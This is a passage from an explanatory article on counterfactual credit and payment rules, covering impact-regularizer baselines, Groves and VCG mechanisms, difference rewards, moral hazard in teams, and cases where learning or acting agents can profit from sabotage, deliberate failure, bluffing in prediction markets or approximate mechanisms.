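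They avoided both problems by comparing each state with what would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This stepwise baseline resembles the difference reward with a null action, which also keeps everything the agent did earlier, and it has the same weakness. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks a few steps later, the vase is also broken in the comparison world at that moment, just as B is already without the tool when the difference reward scores A's help. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by projecting both worlds forward with the agent idle, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it puts the vase on the belt.

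Even the corrected version, the stepwise baseline, can fail. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty. The baseline therefore gives the agent no reason to close the door, even though offsetting would be the right behaviour here.

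Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where a moment of inaction would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would pay no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A disastrous default therefore hides harm when the difference from it counts as a penalty, and inflates the agent's credit when the difference counts as a reward, as it did for the truck on the cliff road. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default policy for each task, but note that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

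## What do the theorems on marginal-contribution payments guarantee?

Economists arrived at marginal-contribution payments while working on a different problem, how to make a good decision for a group when only its members know what they want. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that writes rules for such groups. Parkes gives the example of users competing for disk space on a data server. Only each user knows how much the space is worth to it. If the designer asked users for their values and gave the space to whoever named the highest, every user would exaggerate.

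The designer therefore adds payments. Each participant reports how much every possible outcome is worth to it, the designer picks the outcome with the highest reported total, and participants pay or receive money under a rule they all knew beforehand. Economists call the rule strategyproof if no participant can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, so participants don't have to guess what the others will do.

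### The Groves payment

Let v_i(x) be what outcome x is really worth to participant i, let r_i(x) be what i reports, and let x* be the outcome with the highest reported total. The Groves payment to i is

payment_i = Σ_(j≠i) r_j(x*) − h_i(r_-i)

where r_-i stands for everyone else's reports and h_i is any formula that uses only those reports. A negative payment is a charge. Participant i ends up with

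payoff_i = v_i(x*) + Σ_(j≠i) r_j(x*) − h_i(r_-i)

As with the difference reward, i can't affect the last term, so only the sum of the first two, v_i(x) + Σ_(j≠i) r_j(x), matters to it. If i reports honestly, the designer picks the outcome that maximizes this sum, so no lie can increase it. This holds whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

The proof assumes that each participant cares only about its value for the outcome plus the money it receives, and that the designer finds the outcome with the highest total reported value.

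In the original version, *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973), the participants are managers of a conglomerate's divisions. Each manager knows things the head office doesn't, and a manager who kept only their own division's profit could gain by sending false figures. Groves instead pays each manager that profit plus the profit the head office expects the other divisions to earn, minus a constant. He proves that accurate messages and the best decisions then form an equilibrium, in which no manager gains by changing strategy alone. The managers' private observations have to be independent of one another, but the head office doesn't need to know how accurate the figures are.

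### Clarke's subtracted term

The VCG mechanism uses a version of h_i that Edward Clarke proposed in 1971. It is the highest reported total that the others could have reached without i:

h_i(r_-i) = max_x Σ_(j≠i) r_j(x)

If everyone is honest, i's payoff is the best total with i minus the best total without i, which is i's marginal contribution.

Suppose A and B bid for one item that is worth 10 to A and 7 to B. If both bid honestly, A wins. B would have won if A were absent, so h_A is 7. B receives nothing when A wins, so A's payment is 0 − 7, a charge of 7, which leaves A with a gain of 3. This equals A's marginal contribution, because the total value is 10 with A and 7 without. Any bid above 7 gives A the same result, and any bid below 7 loses A the item and the gain of 3. B gets nothing by bidding honestly, but to win it would have to outbid A and pay 10 for an item worth 7 to it. *The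 Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) presents this second-price auction as a case of the VCG mechanism.

The 7 in this calculation comes from allocating the item again without A. If the designer removed A but still gave B nothing, as in the actual outcome, the subtracted term would be 0 and A would keep all 10. That was the mistake in the example where A took a job that B would have done better. In the auction, the designer holds B's report fixed but reruns the allocation, so the counterfactual includes what B would have received.

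Clarke's term also affects whether anyone wants to take part. Ng and colleagues state that no honest participant loses under it as long as nobody assigns a negative value to any outcome. They also describe a trade in which the seller assigns a negative value to trading because it gives up the good. Suppose the good is worth 10 to the buyer and 7 to the seller. Trading is efficient, and the buyer pays 7, but the seller receives nothing because the buyer gets its preferred outcome whether or not the designer counts the seller's report. The seller would lose 7 by taking part honestly. Lying wouldn't help, since the seller would be charged 10 if its report blocked the trade.

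The designer can fix this by assuming that no trade can happen without the seller. The seller's subtracted term then falls from 10 to 0, so the seller receives 10 for the good and gains 3. The buyer still pays only 7, so someone else has to supply the other 3. As with credit for trained agents, how much a participant receives depends on what the designer assumes would happen without them, although here neither assumption rewards lying.

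### Why only these payments work

Green and Laffont proved in 1977 that if participants can have any valuations, every strategyproof rule that always picks the outcome with the highest total valuation uses Groves payments. A designer therefore can't get the same guarantee more cheaply with another kind of payment. In 1979, Bengt Holmström extended this result to restricted sets of valuations that are smoothly connected, which roughly means that one can move gradually from any valuation in the set to any other without leaving it.

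To see where the condition matters in the auction, suppose B has reported 7, A pays nothing if it loses, and the designer can choose the price A pays if it wins.

- At a price of 9, A should get the item if it is worth 8 to A, but A would rather report a low value and lose than win and be 1 worse off.
- At a price of 5, A shouldn't get the item if it is worth 6 to A, but A would report more than 7 and gain 1.

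Only a price of 7 removes both temptations. The designer could also give A a fixed amount whether it wins or loses, and that amount is part of h_A.

Suppose everyone knows that the item is worth either 10 or 2 to A. A price of 9 then works too, because A gains 1 by honestly reporting 10 and would lose 7 by reporting 10 when the item is worth 2. This price would fail at some values between 2 and 10, but those values can't occur. The gap between the two possible valuations breaks the connectedness condition, so payments outside the Groves family can also make honest reporting A's best choice.

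Where the condition holds, the designer can choose only h_i. Parkes notes that, among the Groves payments that leave no honest participant worse off, Clarke's version minimizes the designer's expected payout. A designer with another goal, such as faster learning, can choose a different h_i without weakening the incentive to be honest.

### From payments to difference rewards

Parkes connects these results to the wonderful life utility, the difference reward with a fixed default. The difference reward leads to the same equilibrium outcome as the VCG mechanism when each agent's action is a report of its valuation, the team reward is the sum of the participants' values, and the default is a null action. In the auction, G is 10 with both bidders and 7 without A, so A's difference reward is 3, which equals the item's value to A minus the price A pays.

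The equivalence concerns equilibrium, and the two can differ when somebody lies. Suppose the item is worth 10 to A and 7 to B, but B reports 12. If A honestly reports 10, B wins, A's payoff is 0 and the true total is 7. If A reports 13, A wins, pays 12 and loses 2, but the true total rises to 10. A's payoff is not factored here, because the lie lowers it while raising the true total. Parkes shows that Groves payoffs are factored when the other participants report honestly. When B lies, honesty is still A's best choice, but it no longer ensures the best result for the group.

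A difference reward computed from the true G doesn't have this problem, because Wolpert and Tumer's designer already knows how to score every result. An auctioneer has to learn private values from people who might lie. Parkes lists this difference as one of the main ones between the two fields. An auctioneer can also only add payments to what the participants already want, while the designer of a learning system sets the agents' rewards directly. Economists usually assume that participants will find their equilibrium strategies, while Wolpert and Tumer start from simple learners that adjust as they go.

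Parkes writes that, from the viewpoint of mechanism design, the first two differences would make the designer's problem trivial because they leave no incentive issues to solve. This is true if every agent receives G, since the agents then have no separate interests, but not for every reward derived from G. For example, A increased the sum of its difference rewards by locking away the shared tool.

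### Payments that are easier to learn from

Under a strategyproof rule, honest reporting is an agent's best strategy, but a simple learner still has to discover this from its own payoffs. Parkes proposes choosing h_i to make that easier. Wolpert and Tumer had found that a default close to an agent's average behavior gives a clearer signal than removing the agent. The VCG-WLU mechanism applies this idea to payments by replacing Clarke's term with the total that the group would reach if agent i had an average valuation and the others' reports stayed the same.

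Take an auction where every value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. Suppose the highest rival report is 0.3.

| The bidder's value | Result | Payoff, VCG | Payoff, VCG-WLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Wins | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| 0.2 | Loses | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |

The bidder can't influence either subtracted term, so it has the same incentive to report honestly under both rules. But under VCG-WLU, the losing bidder pays 0.2 and receives nothing. Parkes accepts that some participants will regret taking part, and requires only that they expect to gain before they learn their own values. This auction meets that requirement. When the highest rival report is 0.3, a bidder's expected gain is 0.245 under VCG and 0.045 under VCG-WLU.

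Parkes tested the rules on simple learners. A third rule set h_i to zero, which gave every agent the whole group's value. Each agent chose which of six fixed multiples of its true value to report, and kept an estimate of how well each multiple had paid. After 200 rounds of random choices, groups of five learned for 2,000 rounds and groups of three for 1,000. Parkes averaged the results over 40 runs.

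Under both VCG and VCG-WLU, agents came closer to honest reporting and the item went to the right bidder more reliably than when everyone received the group's value. Honesty was the best strategy under all three rules, so the difference came from how clearly an agent could see the effect of its own report. VCG-WLU was slightly better than VCG early on with five agents and clearly better with three. The two rules differ only when the second-highest report is below the average value of 0.5. If everyone is honest, that happens in half of auctions with three agents and 19% of auctions with five.

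In the other test, a congestion problem, each player had a private tolerance for crowding at a bar, and the designer used the players' reports to decide who should attend. VCG-WLU did better than VCG with four players and with eight, and both rules did better than giving everyone the group's value. Parkes plots efficiency, the share of the best possible total that the group achieved, on a scale that starts at 95% or 96%, so the differences were small. He also tuned the learning settings separately for each rule. This gave each rule a fair chance, but the results don't show how the rules would compare without tuning.

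The experiments support using a counterfactual payment to teach honest reporting. They don't test whether agents would learn to weaken one another, because each round started fresh and no report could change what the other agents could do later.

### When the team has to pay its own members

The buyer and the seller could both receive their marginal contributions only if somebody else supplied 3. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found a related difficulty in teams. Each member chooses how hard to work and bears the burden of that effort. The members can observe what the team produces but not each other's effort, and they have to divide exactly that output among themselves.

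Suppose each member of a two-person team produces 1 unit of value per unit of effort, and working at level a costs a member a²/2. The surplus is largest when both work at level 1. The team then produces 2 at a total cost of 1, leaving a surplus of 1. If the members split the output equally, each bears the full cost of its effort but receives only half of what that effort produces, so each works at level 0.5. The team then produces 1 at a total cost of 0.25, and the surplus falls to 0.75.

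Unequal shares don't help, because a member chooses the efficient level of effort only if it receives the full value of its last bit of effort. Its pay must therefore rise by 1 for every extra unit the team produces. If both members are paid this way, total pay rises by 2 while output rises by 1. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this argument rules out only smooth payment rules. Another scheme might have sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target.

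Border works through a more careful proof that covers those schemes too. Suppose both members work at level 1, and one considers cutting its effort to 0.9. Output would fall from 2 to 1.9, and the member would save 0.095 in effort. To deter this, its pay must fall by at least 0.095. But nobody can tell which member slacked, so the other's pay must fall by at least as much. Total pay would then have to fall by at least 0.19, but output falls by only 0.1. So no rule that always divides exactly what the team produces can make the efficient effort an equilibrium.

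An outside party solves the problem by covering the difference between output and pay. For example, it could pay each member the whole output minus 1. Each member then receives the full value of its extra effort, so it works at level 1. Output is 2 and each member receives 1, so total pay equals output. If output falls to 1.9, each member receives 0.9 and the outside party keeps 0.1. If output rises to 2.1, the outside party adds 0.1. Holmström sees this as a new role for the principal, the owner or employer outside the team, and argues that it gives firms with a principal an advantage over partnerships that divide all output among their members.

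In Border's version, the outside party could pay each member 0.8 if output reaches a target of 2 and nothing otherwise. That covers each member's effort cost of 0.5, so neither gains by slacking alone. But both doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one member would have to bear a cost of 2 to reach the target alone. The outside party also has a reason to want the team to fail, since it keeps 0.4 if the team succeeds and 1.9 if output is 1.9. It could secretly pay one member 1 to work at level 0.9, which would leave both itself and that member better off. Eswaran and Kotwal raised this objection in 1984.

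The result also assumes that members care only about the average amount they receive. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) studies members who dislike risk. With such members, an outside party can't always induce the efficient effort, while a contract that divides the whole output sometimes can. Rasmusen's "massacre" contract punishes every member but one when output is low.

### Training rewards and real money

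Marginal contributions can add up to more than the team earns, the same amount, or less. If each agent's output can be measured separately and the team's earnings are the sum of those outputs, the difference rewards add up to the team's earnings and no outside party is needed. In the two-of-three project, however, a sponsor who paid the difference rewards in cash would owe 20 for a project worth 10 if only A and B contributed, and nothing if all three did.

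This hardly matters for synthetic rewards, the numbers that a training program assigns to agents, because no one has to fund them. Groves likewise notes that if managers' compensation is only a set of "success indicators", it doesn't have to add up to any particular share of the organization's payoff. In *A Study on Teaming Mechanisms in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Matsunami (2022) included a VCG-style charge in each learning agent's reward, based on how the others would have fared without that agent. Matsunami reports that the charges could raise the group's total utility in two test scenarios.

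The size of the reward usually matters less in training, too. A worker who receives half of the output works less because they still bear all of the effort. An agent that receives half of G, and has no other reward or penalty, has the same best policy as one that receives all of G. Groves likewise finds that any positive share of the total payoff gives managers the right incentive when all divisional profits go to the head office and the managers have no separate stake in them. The size matters again if the designer penalizes an agent for something that G leaves out, such as the computing time it uses.

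When several companies supply agents for a joint task, they bear costs and are paid in real money. Whoever promises to pay each company its marginal contribution needs money to cover the difference if the payments total more than the team earns. Requiring the total to equal the team's earnings weakens the guarantee, and an outside party who keeps the surplus may have interests of its own.

Fixed prizes cause a similar problem. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that comparing workers is useful when it reveals something about what each one did, for example by filtering out luck that affected them all. But he warns that people who work together may cooperate less or collude if they are judged against one another. A designer who keeps only the ten agents with the highest credit also sets agents against one another, even though no one is paid.

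Holmström's experience with incentives made him cautious about strong financial rewards inside firms. He thinks it is sometimes best for firms not to pay for performance at all, and cites Wells Fargo, where strong but misaligned bonuses led some managers to sell fake accounts.

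## Where do those guarantees stop for agents that act and learn?

The VCG theorems assume that participants only report their values, and do so once. They also assume that the designer finds the best outcome for those reports, and that participants recognize honesty as their best choice. Agents that act in a shared environment and learn from experience can violate any of these assumptions.

### Weakening a rival before the auction

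In the auction where the item is worth 10 to A and 7 to B, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3. But A might be able to act before the auction, for instance by damaging the equipment B needs to use the item. The table assumes that both bid honestly afterwards and that sabotage costs nothing.

| Before the auction | Value to A | Value to B | Winner pays | A's gain | B's gain | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
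| Nobody interferes | 10 | 7 | A pays 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| A damages B's equipment | 10 | 2 | A pays 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| B damages A's equipment | 2 | 7 | B pays 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

A raises its marginal contribution from 3 to 8 by cutting B's value to 2, which adds nothing to the total. The extra 5 comes from the auctioneer, who collects 2 instead of 7. A would still profit if the sabotage cost it 4, and that 4 would be pure waste. B's sabotage is worse for the group because B gains 5 by destroying 3 of the total value. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in all three cases, so the theorem holds, but it doesn't cover what agents do before they bid. Similarly, the difference reward correctly scored A's help after A had locked away the shared tool.

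Bidders who can only raise their own value don't cause this problem. If B could raise its value from 7 to 12, it would win, pay 10 and gain 2. The total value would also rise by 2, so B would invest exactly when the investment cost less than it was worth to the group. *Investment Incentives in Near-Optimal Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues, 2020) states that the second-price auction remains fully optimal when one bidder can invest in its own value. *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns* (Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers, 2015) shows that a mechanism that always chooses the best outcome leads to efficient investment if and only if it is strategyproof.

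When several bidders can invest, the one that does may still not be the one with the lowest cost. Suppose the item is worth 7 to both A and B, and either can raise its own value to 10, A at a cost of 1 and B at a cost of 2. If B has already invested, A gains nothing by doing the same, and B is 1 better off than if it hadn't invested. Neither has a reason to change its decision, although the group would have saved 1 if A had invested instead.

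B's investment is harmless because it doesn't affect B's subtracted term, whereas sabotage lowers the saboteur's own subtracted term. Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Mechanism Design with General Ex-Ante Investments*, study the general case, in which agents take hidden actions that can influence everyone's values and then report to a designer who has already committed to a payment rule. Their examples include research, patent control, headhunting and negative campaigns. They prove that VCG with Clarke's term, which they call the pivot mechanism, fails to induce efficient actions except in special cases. Their intuition is that each agent is "tempted to weaken other agents" to exaggerate its marginal contribution. They credit Krahmer and Strausz (2007), in *VCG mechanisms and efficient ex ante investments with externalities*, with the same observation for one-dimensional investments.

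Matsushima and Noda also work out which payment rules are left. Imagine that the world can end up in one of three states, so that a payment rule for A is a list of three numbers. Suppose one rule already makes the right hidden action A's best choice, and the designer wants to add z₁, z₂ and z₃ to the payments. If A changes its action slightly, the probabilities of the states change by t₁, t₂ and t₃, which add up to zero. A's expected extra payment then changes by

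z₁t₁ + z₂t₂ + z₃t₃

This has to be zero, or A would gain by moving its action slightly one way or the other. So if A's action shifts probability between the first two states, z₁ must equal z₂. If A can also shift probability between the last two, z₂ must equal z₃, and the designer can add only a constant. In general, each new kind of hidden action removes one dimension from the set of payment rules that work.

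If agents can shift the probabilities in every direction, only the rule that Matsushima and Noda call pure-VCG induces efficient actions. It pays each agent the others' total value and charges a fee fixed in advance. With a fee of 7 in the auction, A gains 10 − 7 = 3 whether the item is worth 7 or 2 to B, so A has no reason to damage B's equipment. B also gains 3 if it leaves A's equipment alone, because it receives A's value of 10 and pays the fee. If B damages A's equipment, it wins an item worth 7, pays the fee of 7 and gains nothing.

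This protection leaves the auctioneer with 4 instead of 7, because B now receives money for losing. Honest bidders can also be worse off, since the designer has to set the fee before anyone knows the values. If the item turned out to be worth 2 to A and 1 to B, each would be 5 worse off. Matsushima and Noda point out that a designer who could choose the rule after the agents had acted would prefer the pivot mechanism, which raises more revenue. Agents who expected this would go back to inefficient actions.

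In training, the equivalent of pure-VCG gives every agent the team reward minus a constant, which loses the clearer signal of counterfactual credit. Matsushima and Noda show that if each agent's hidden actions affect only its own private information, any rule whose expected payments match those of some VCG mechanism also works. This is why investment in one's own value caused no trouble.

An agent can also reduce competition by buying out its rivals. Suppose a buyer runs a second-price procurement auction for one job, in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. Three suppliers have costs of 2, 4 and 9. The cheapest would normally receive 4, but if it first pays the second to stay out, it receives 9 for the same work. It can offer up to 5 for this without ending up worse off, and the second supplier would otherwise have earned nothing. *Essays on Speculation, Joint Bidding,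 and Dynamic Entry in Auctions* (Deng, 2023) studies speculators who acquire items from several sellers before a procurement auction, and finds that this always brings a positive expected profit under second-price rules.

### Promising work and not doing it

The theorems also assume that the chosen outcome happens. If the designer pays agents for what they agreed to do, an agent may do better by taking the payment and skipping the work.

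Zhang and de Weerdt give a small planning example in *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*. Agent 1 values a goal at 10, and reaching it takes two steps in order. Agent 1 can do only the first, at a cost of 8, and agent 2 can do the second, at a cost of 1. The plan is worth carrying out because it creates a surplus of 10 − 8 − 1 = 1. VCG pays agent 2 what its presence adds for agent 1, which is 10 − 8 = 2.

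| Agent 2's choice | Net gain if payment follows the plan | Net gain if payment follows the result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the second step | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Deliberately fails | 2 | −8 |

If the payment follows the plan, agent 2 earns 1 by working and 2 by failing. If it fails, agent 1 has already spent 8 on the first step and gets nothing for it. The designer can fix this by setting the payments after seeing what happens. Agent 1's result is −8 if agent 2 fails, so agent 2 would then owe 8 and would rather do its step.

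Paying by results weakens the guarantee, however. If agent 1 expected agent 2 to fail, it could avoid the loss of 8 by claiming that its goal was worth only 8, since the designer would then reject the plan. Honesty is therefore no longer a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other agents do. Zhang and de Weerdt prove that when agents can fail on purpose and their actions depend on one another, no payment rule can make honesty dominant in a mechanism that always chooses the best plan, even if the designer detects every failure.

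The proposed alternative is a mechanism with compensation, which fines any agent that the designer catches failing enough to wipe out any possible gain and pays the others enough to cover their losses. In the example, agent 1 gets back at least the 8 it spent. Honest agents never lose under this rule, and honesty is each agent's best choice as long as the others are honest too. A stronger guarantee requires the designer to verify each agent's true abilities and costs during the work, which may be possible for running times, for example, but not for private intentions.

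Agents can also fail by accident, which Porter, Ronen, Shoham and Tennenholtz studied in 2008 as fault-tolerant mechanism design. Paying by results helps here too. Suppose a task is worth 10. A cheap contractor would spend 1 on it and succeed half the time, while a careful one would spend 3 and succeed 90% of the time. The expected surplus is 4 with the cheap contractor and 6 with the careful one. If the winner receives 10 for success and nothing for failure, and in either case pays the surplus expected from the other contractor, the careful one expects to gain 9 − 4 − 3 = 2. The cheap one could win the job by claiming that it never fails, but it would then expect 5 − 6 − 1 = −2.

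The careful contractor still owes 4 whenever it fails through bad luck. Zhang and de Weerdt report that Porter and colleagues proved that when tasks depend on each other, no mechanism can combine honesty as a dominant strategy, the best plan, no loss for honest participants and no loss for the designer. Zhang and de Weerdt also see no direct way to combine the two approaches, because a designer can't tell a deliberate failure from an accident, so their fine would punish an unlucky agent as harshly as a dishonest one.

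Difference rewards are normally calculated from what the team actually achieved, so they don't reward agent 2 for failing. With agent 1's step held fixed, agent 2's credit is 1 − (−8) = 9 for working and −8 − (−8) = 0 for failing. The problem is more likely to appear when companies hire out agents and charge in advance for the contribution they promise. Even if everyone carries out the plan, VCG need not be truthful. *Implementation with ex post hidden actions* (Koch, 2020) shows that truthfulness can fail when participants take hidden actions that change how they value the outcomes, and that this can happen in auctions for the right to enter a market.

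### Misleading the next forecaster

A participant that can act more than once may give up some credit now to change what the others do next. Prediction markets are a clear example, because some pay each forecaster a form of counterfactual credit.

In a market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson devised, the current price is the group's estimate of the probability that an event will happen. Anyone can replace it with a new estimate. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of its own estimate minus the score of the estimate it replaced. The logarithmic version uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the estimate gave to what actually happened. A trader that believes the probability is q and moves the price from r to p expects to earn

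q · ln(p/r) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

This is highest when p = q, so a trader with only one chance to trade should report its true belief. The estimate it replaces serves as the default, which the trader can't affect within a single trade.

Suppose the price is 0.5 and A correctly believes that the probability is 0.8. A could report 0.8 immediately, or it could first move the price below 0.5.

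| What happens | A's first trade | A's second trade | A's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.193 | none | 0.193 |
| A moves it to 0.3, then to 0.8 | −0.341 | 0.534 | 0.193 |
| A moves it to 0.3, B moves it to 0.2, A moves it to 0.8 | −0.341 | 0.832 | 0.490 |

Bluffing doesn't change A's total if nobody reacts, because the intermediate price cancels out. If B mistakes the bluff for real information and pushes the price further down, A earns credit for correcting B's mistake as well as its own. B loses 0.298 in expectation, which is exactly what A gains compared with honest trading. The final forecast is 0.8 in every case, so bluffing doesn't make it more accurate, and anyone who relied on the price in the meantime would have been misled.

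A sensible B would take into account that A might be bluffing. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, therefore look for equilibria, in which each trader does its best given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly given the others' strategies. They find that whether a trader gains by bluffing depends on how the traders' private information is related.

Honest trading is the only equilibrium if the traders' signals are independent given the true outcome. Chen and colleagues give the example of a batch of products made from either good or poor materials. Each product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if they are poor. Buyers who each know whether their own product broke have independent signals in this sense, because the quality of the materials is already fixed and, given that quality, one product's breaking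 doesn't change the chance that another breaks.

In such cases, trading first is more profitable. For example, if an event has even odds and two traders each have a private clue that is right 80% of the time, the first expects to earn 0.193 and the second 0.126 when both trade honestly. The second earns less because the price already reflects some of what it knows. Chen and colleagues prove that the first trader can't do better by hiding its information, since the second trader's expected profit is lowest when the first is honest.

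The result reverses if the signals are independent and together determine the outcome, as votes do in an election. Suppose a proposal passes only if A and B both vote for it, each knows only its own vote, and each votes yes half the time. The market starts at 0.25. If both trade honestly, the first to trade expects to earn 0.216 and the second 0.347, so each would rather wait for the other to reveal its vote. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium for such signals when a trader can trade again later. If the market never closes, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades.

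Their remedy is to shrink the payoffs from later trades. In the bluffing example, A loses 0.341 at once and earns 0.832 later. If the designer multiplies the later amount by anything below 0.64, A does better to report 0.8 immediately, even if it is sure that B would fall for the bluff. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that with discounting, the market price in every equilibrium approaches the price that reflects everyone's information at an exponential rate, though some traders may still hold back for a while. But discounting also reduces the reward for supplying information that nobody had earlier.

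### When the designer can't find the best outcome

If the designer's method sometimes misses the best outcome, a participant may be able to help it by lying.

*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) illustrates this with a deliberately bad method that gives an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. The item is worth $2 million to Alice, $1.7 million to Bob and $1 million to Carol. If they bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid $1.5 million, because she would then be the second-highest bidder and get the item at the same price. Bob could then respond by bidding less than Alice.

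Alice's lie raises the true total from $1.7 million to $2 million. Nisan and Ronen show that the VCG formula ties each participant's payoff to the group's total even when the designer's method is imperfect, so if the others report honestly, a participant gains from a lie only if it leads to an outcome with a higher true total. But several participants trying this at once can lower the total. If Alice cuts her bid to $0.9 million while Bob cuts his to $1.4 million, Carol becomes the second-highest bidder and wins, and the total falls to $1 million.

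In a combinatorial auction, bidders name prices for bundles of items, such as a pair of neighbouring radio licences. The number of ways to divide the items grows so quickly that finding the best division is computationally infeasible in large cases, so designers use faster methods that give good but imperfect results. Nisan and Ronen prove that with essentially all such methods, VCG payments no longer guarantee truthfulness, and bidders can sometimes gain by misreporting their values. The exceptions always find the best outcome within a restricted set. For example, a designer could sell everything as one bundle to the highest bidder, and bidders would then have no reason to lie. But if A wants only the first item and B wants only the second, one of them gets nothing, although both could have had what they wanted.

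The proposed second-chance mechanism lets participants help openly. Each participant reports its values and may also submit an appeal, which tells the method to try a different set of inputs. The designer then keeps whichever outcome has the highest total value according to the original reports. Alice could report $2 million and ask the designer to try a bid of $1.5 million, which would lead to the better outcome without her having to lie. A participant who knows of a useful lie can therefore do at least as well by reporting honestly and submitting the lie as an appeal, although this doesn't make honesty a dominant strategy.

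Other researchers accept a weaker or narrower guarantee. *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Hartline and Lucier, 2009) shows how to convert any approximate method into one that makes honesty an equilibrium, with almost no loss in quality. The conversion applies when a single number describes each participant's private value, and honesty is a participant's best choice only on average and only if the others are honest. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) describes how to modify VCG for auctions of many identical items so that a computer can run it quickly, with a limited loss of total value.

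The payments can be wrong even if the outcome is nearly right. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) points out that a VCG price is a difference between two approximate quantities. Suppose the total value is 1,000 with A and 995 without it, and the designer can calculate each total to within 1%. Each total may then be off by about 10, so the estimate of A's contribution, which is actually 5, could be anywhere from about −15 to 25. Credit for trained agents has the same weakness when a designer subtracts one learned estimate from another, especially in a large team, where each agent's contribution is a small part of the total.

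Approximation also undermines the reassuring result about investing in one's own value. Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues (2023) show in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment* that some truthful auctions using approximate methods guarantee nearly 100% of the best total value when bidders' values are fixed, but guarantee none of it once bidders can invest beforehand.

For example, suppose the designer could serve two bidders, A and B, but uses a shortcut that always serves A for free and serves B only if B's value is more than 1% of A's. Whatever the values, this achieves at least 99% of the best total. Suppose B's value is 1, and A can pay 99.9 to raise its own value from 0 to 100. A invests because it gains 0.1. The shortcut then drops B, leaving the group with 100 − 99.9 = 0.1. The group would have had 1 without the investment, or 1.1 with the investment and both bidders served.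 The outcome is therefore worth 99% of the best total before subtracting the investment cost, but 9% afterwards. If the investment cost were closer to 100, that second share would fall towards zero.

The failure occurs because A's higher value hurts B even though A would have been served anyway, and A pays nothing for the harm. Akbarpour and colleagues prove that a method's guarantee still holds when agents can invest if and only if such effects, which they call confirming negative externalities, are small enough. They also study the knapsack problem, in which the designer chooses which requests to fit into a limited capacity, and give fast methods that avoid these effects and come close to 100% with and without investment.

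### When learners don't discover that honesty pays

Even in a second-price auction, a learning program's payoffs may not tell it enough to discover that honesty is best.

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who tell a bidding program what an item is worth to them and let it compete in a long series of auctions. The programs minimize regret, so over time they earn almost as much as they would have by always making the single bid that turned out best. One regret-minimizing method, multiplicative weights, gives every possible bid a weight, increases the weights of bids that would have been profitable in the latest auction, and chooses its next bid at random in proportion to the weights.

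In their main example, the item is worth 1 to the first user and 0.5 to the second. If both programs bid honestly, the first user's program would win every auction and pay 0.5. In a simulation of five million auctions, it won all but a few early ones but paid only about 0.27 on average.

The first program learns early on to bid above 0.5. After that, the second program loses and earns zero whether it bids 0.2 or 0.5, so it doesn't learn to favor either bid. Its bids stay spread out between 0 and 0.5, and their average sets the price. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that when the programs use multiplicative weights, the second program's bids never settle on its true value.

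The low price gives users a reason to lie to their own programs. If the first user valued the item at 0.4 and reported that honestly, they would lose every auction to the second user, who values it at 0.5. By claiming a value of 1, the first user would win almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27 and gain about 0.13 each time. The group would lose, because the item would go to the user who values it less. So a rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy for bidders need not do so for people who bid through learning programs.

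First-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids, show the opposite pattern. Bidders normally bid less than their true values. But Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, for a broad class of regret-minimizing programs, if the bidding settles down, the user with the higher value wins and pays close to the other user's value. The users then in effect face a second-price auction and gain nothing by misinforming their programs.

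This advantage disappears in a more complicated first-price auction for two advertising slots, where the second slot gets half as many clicks as the first. When two users with equal values reported them honestly to their programs, the auctioneer received 31% of the total value. That share fell to 11% when the users reported strategically, with one exaggerating as much as possible and the other understating somewhat.

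*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem extends beyond second-price auctions to truthful auctions in general, if they always produce the same result from the same bids and both programs use multiplicative weights. The loser keeps bidding below its value on average unless its program adjusts strictly faster than the winner's. In that case, it learns to bid its true value in many of these auctions, including the second-price auction.

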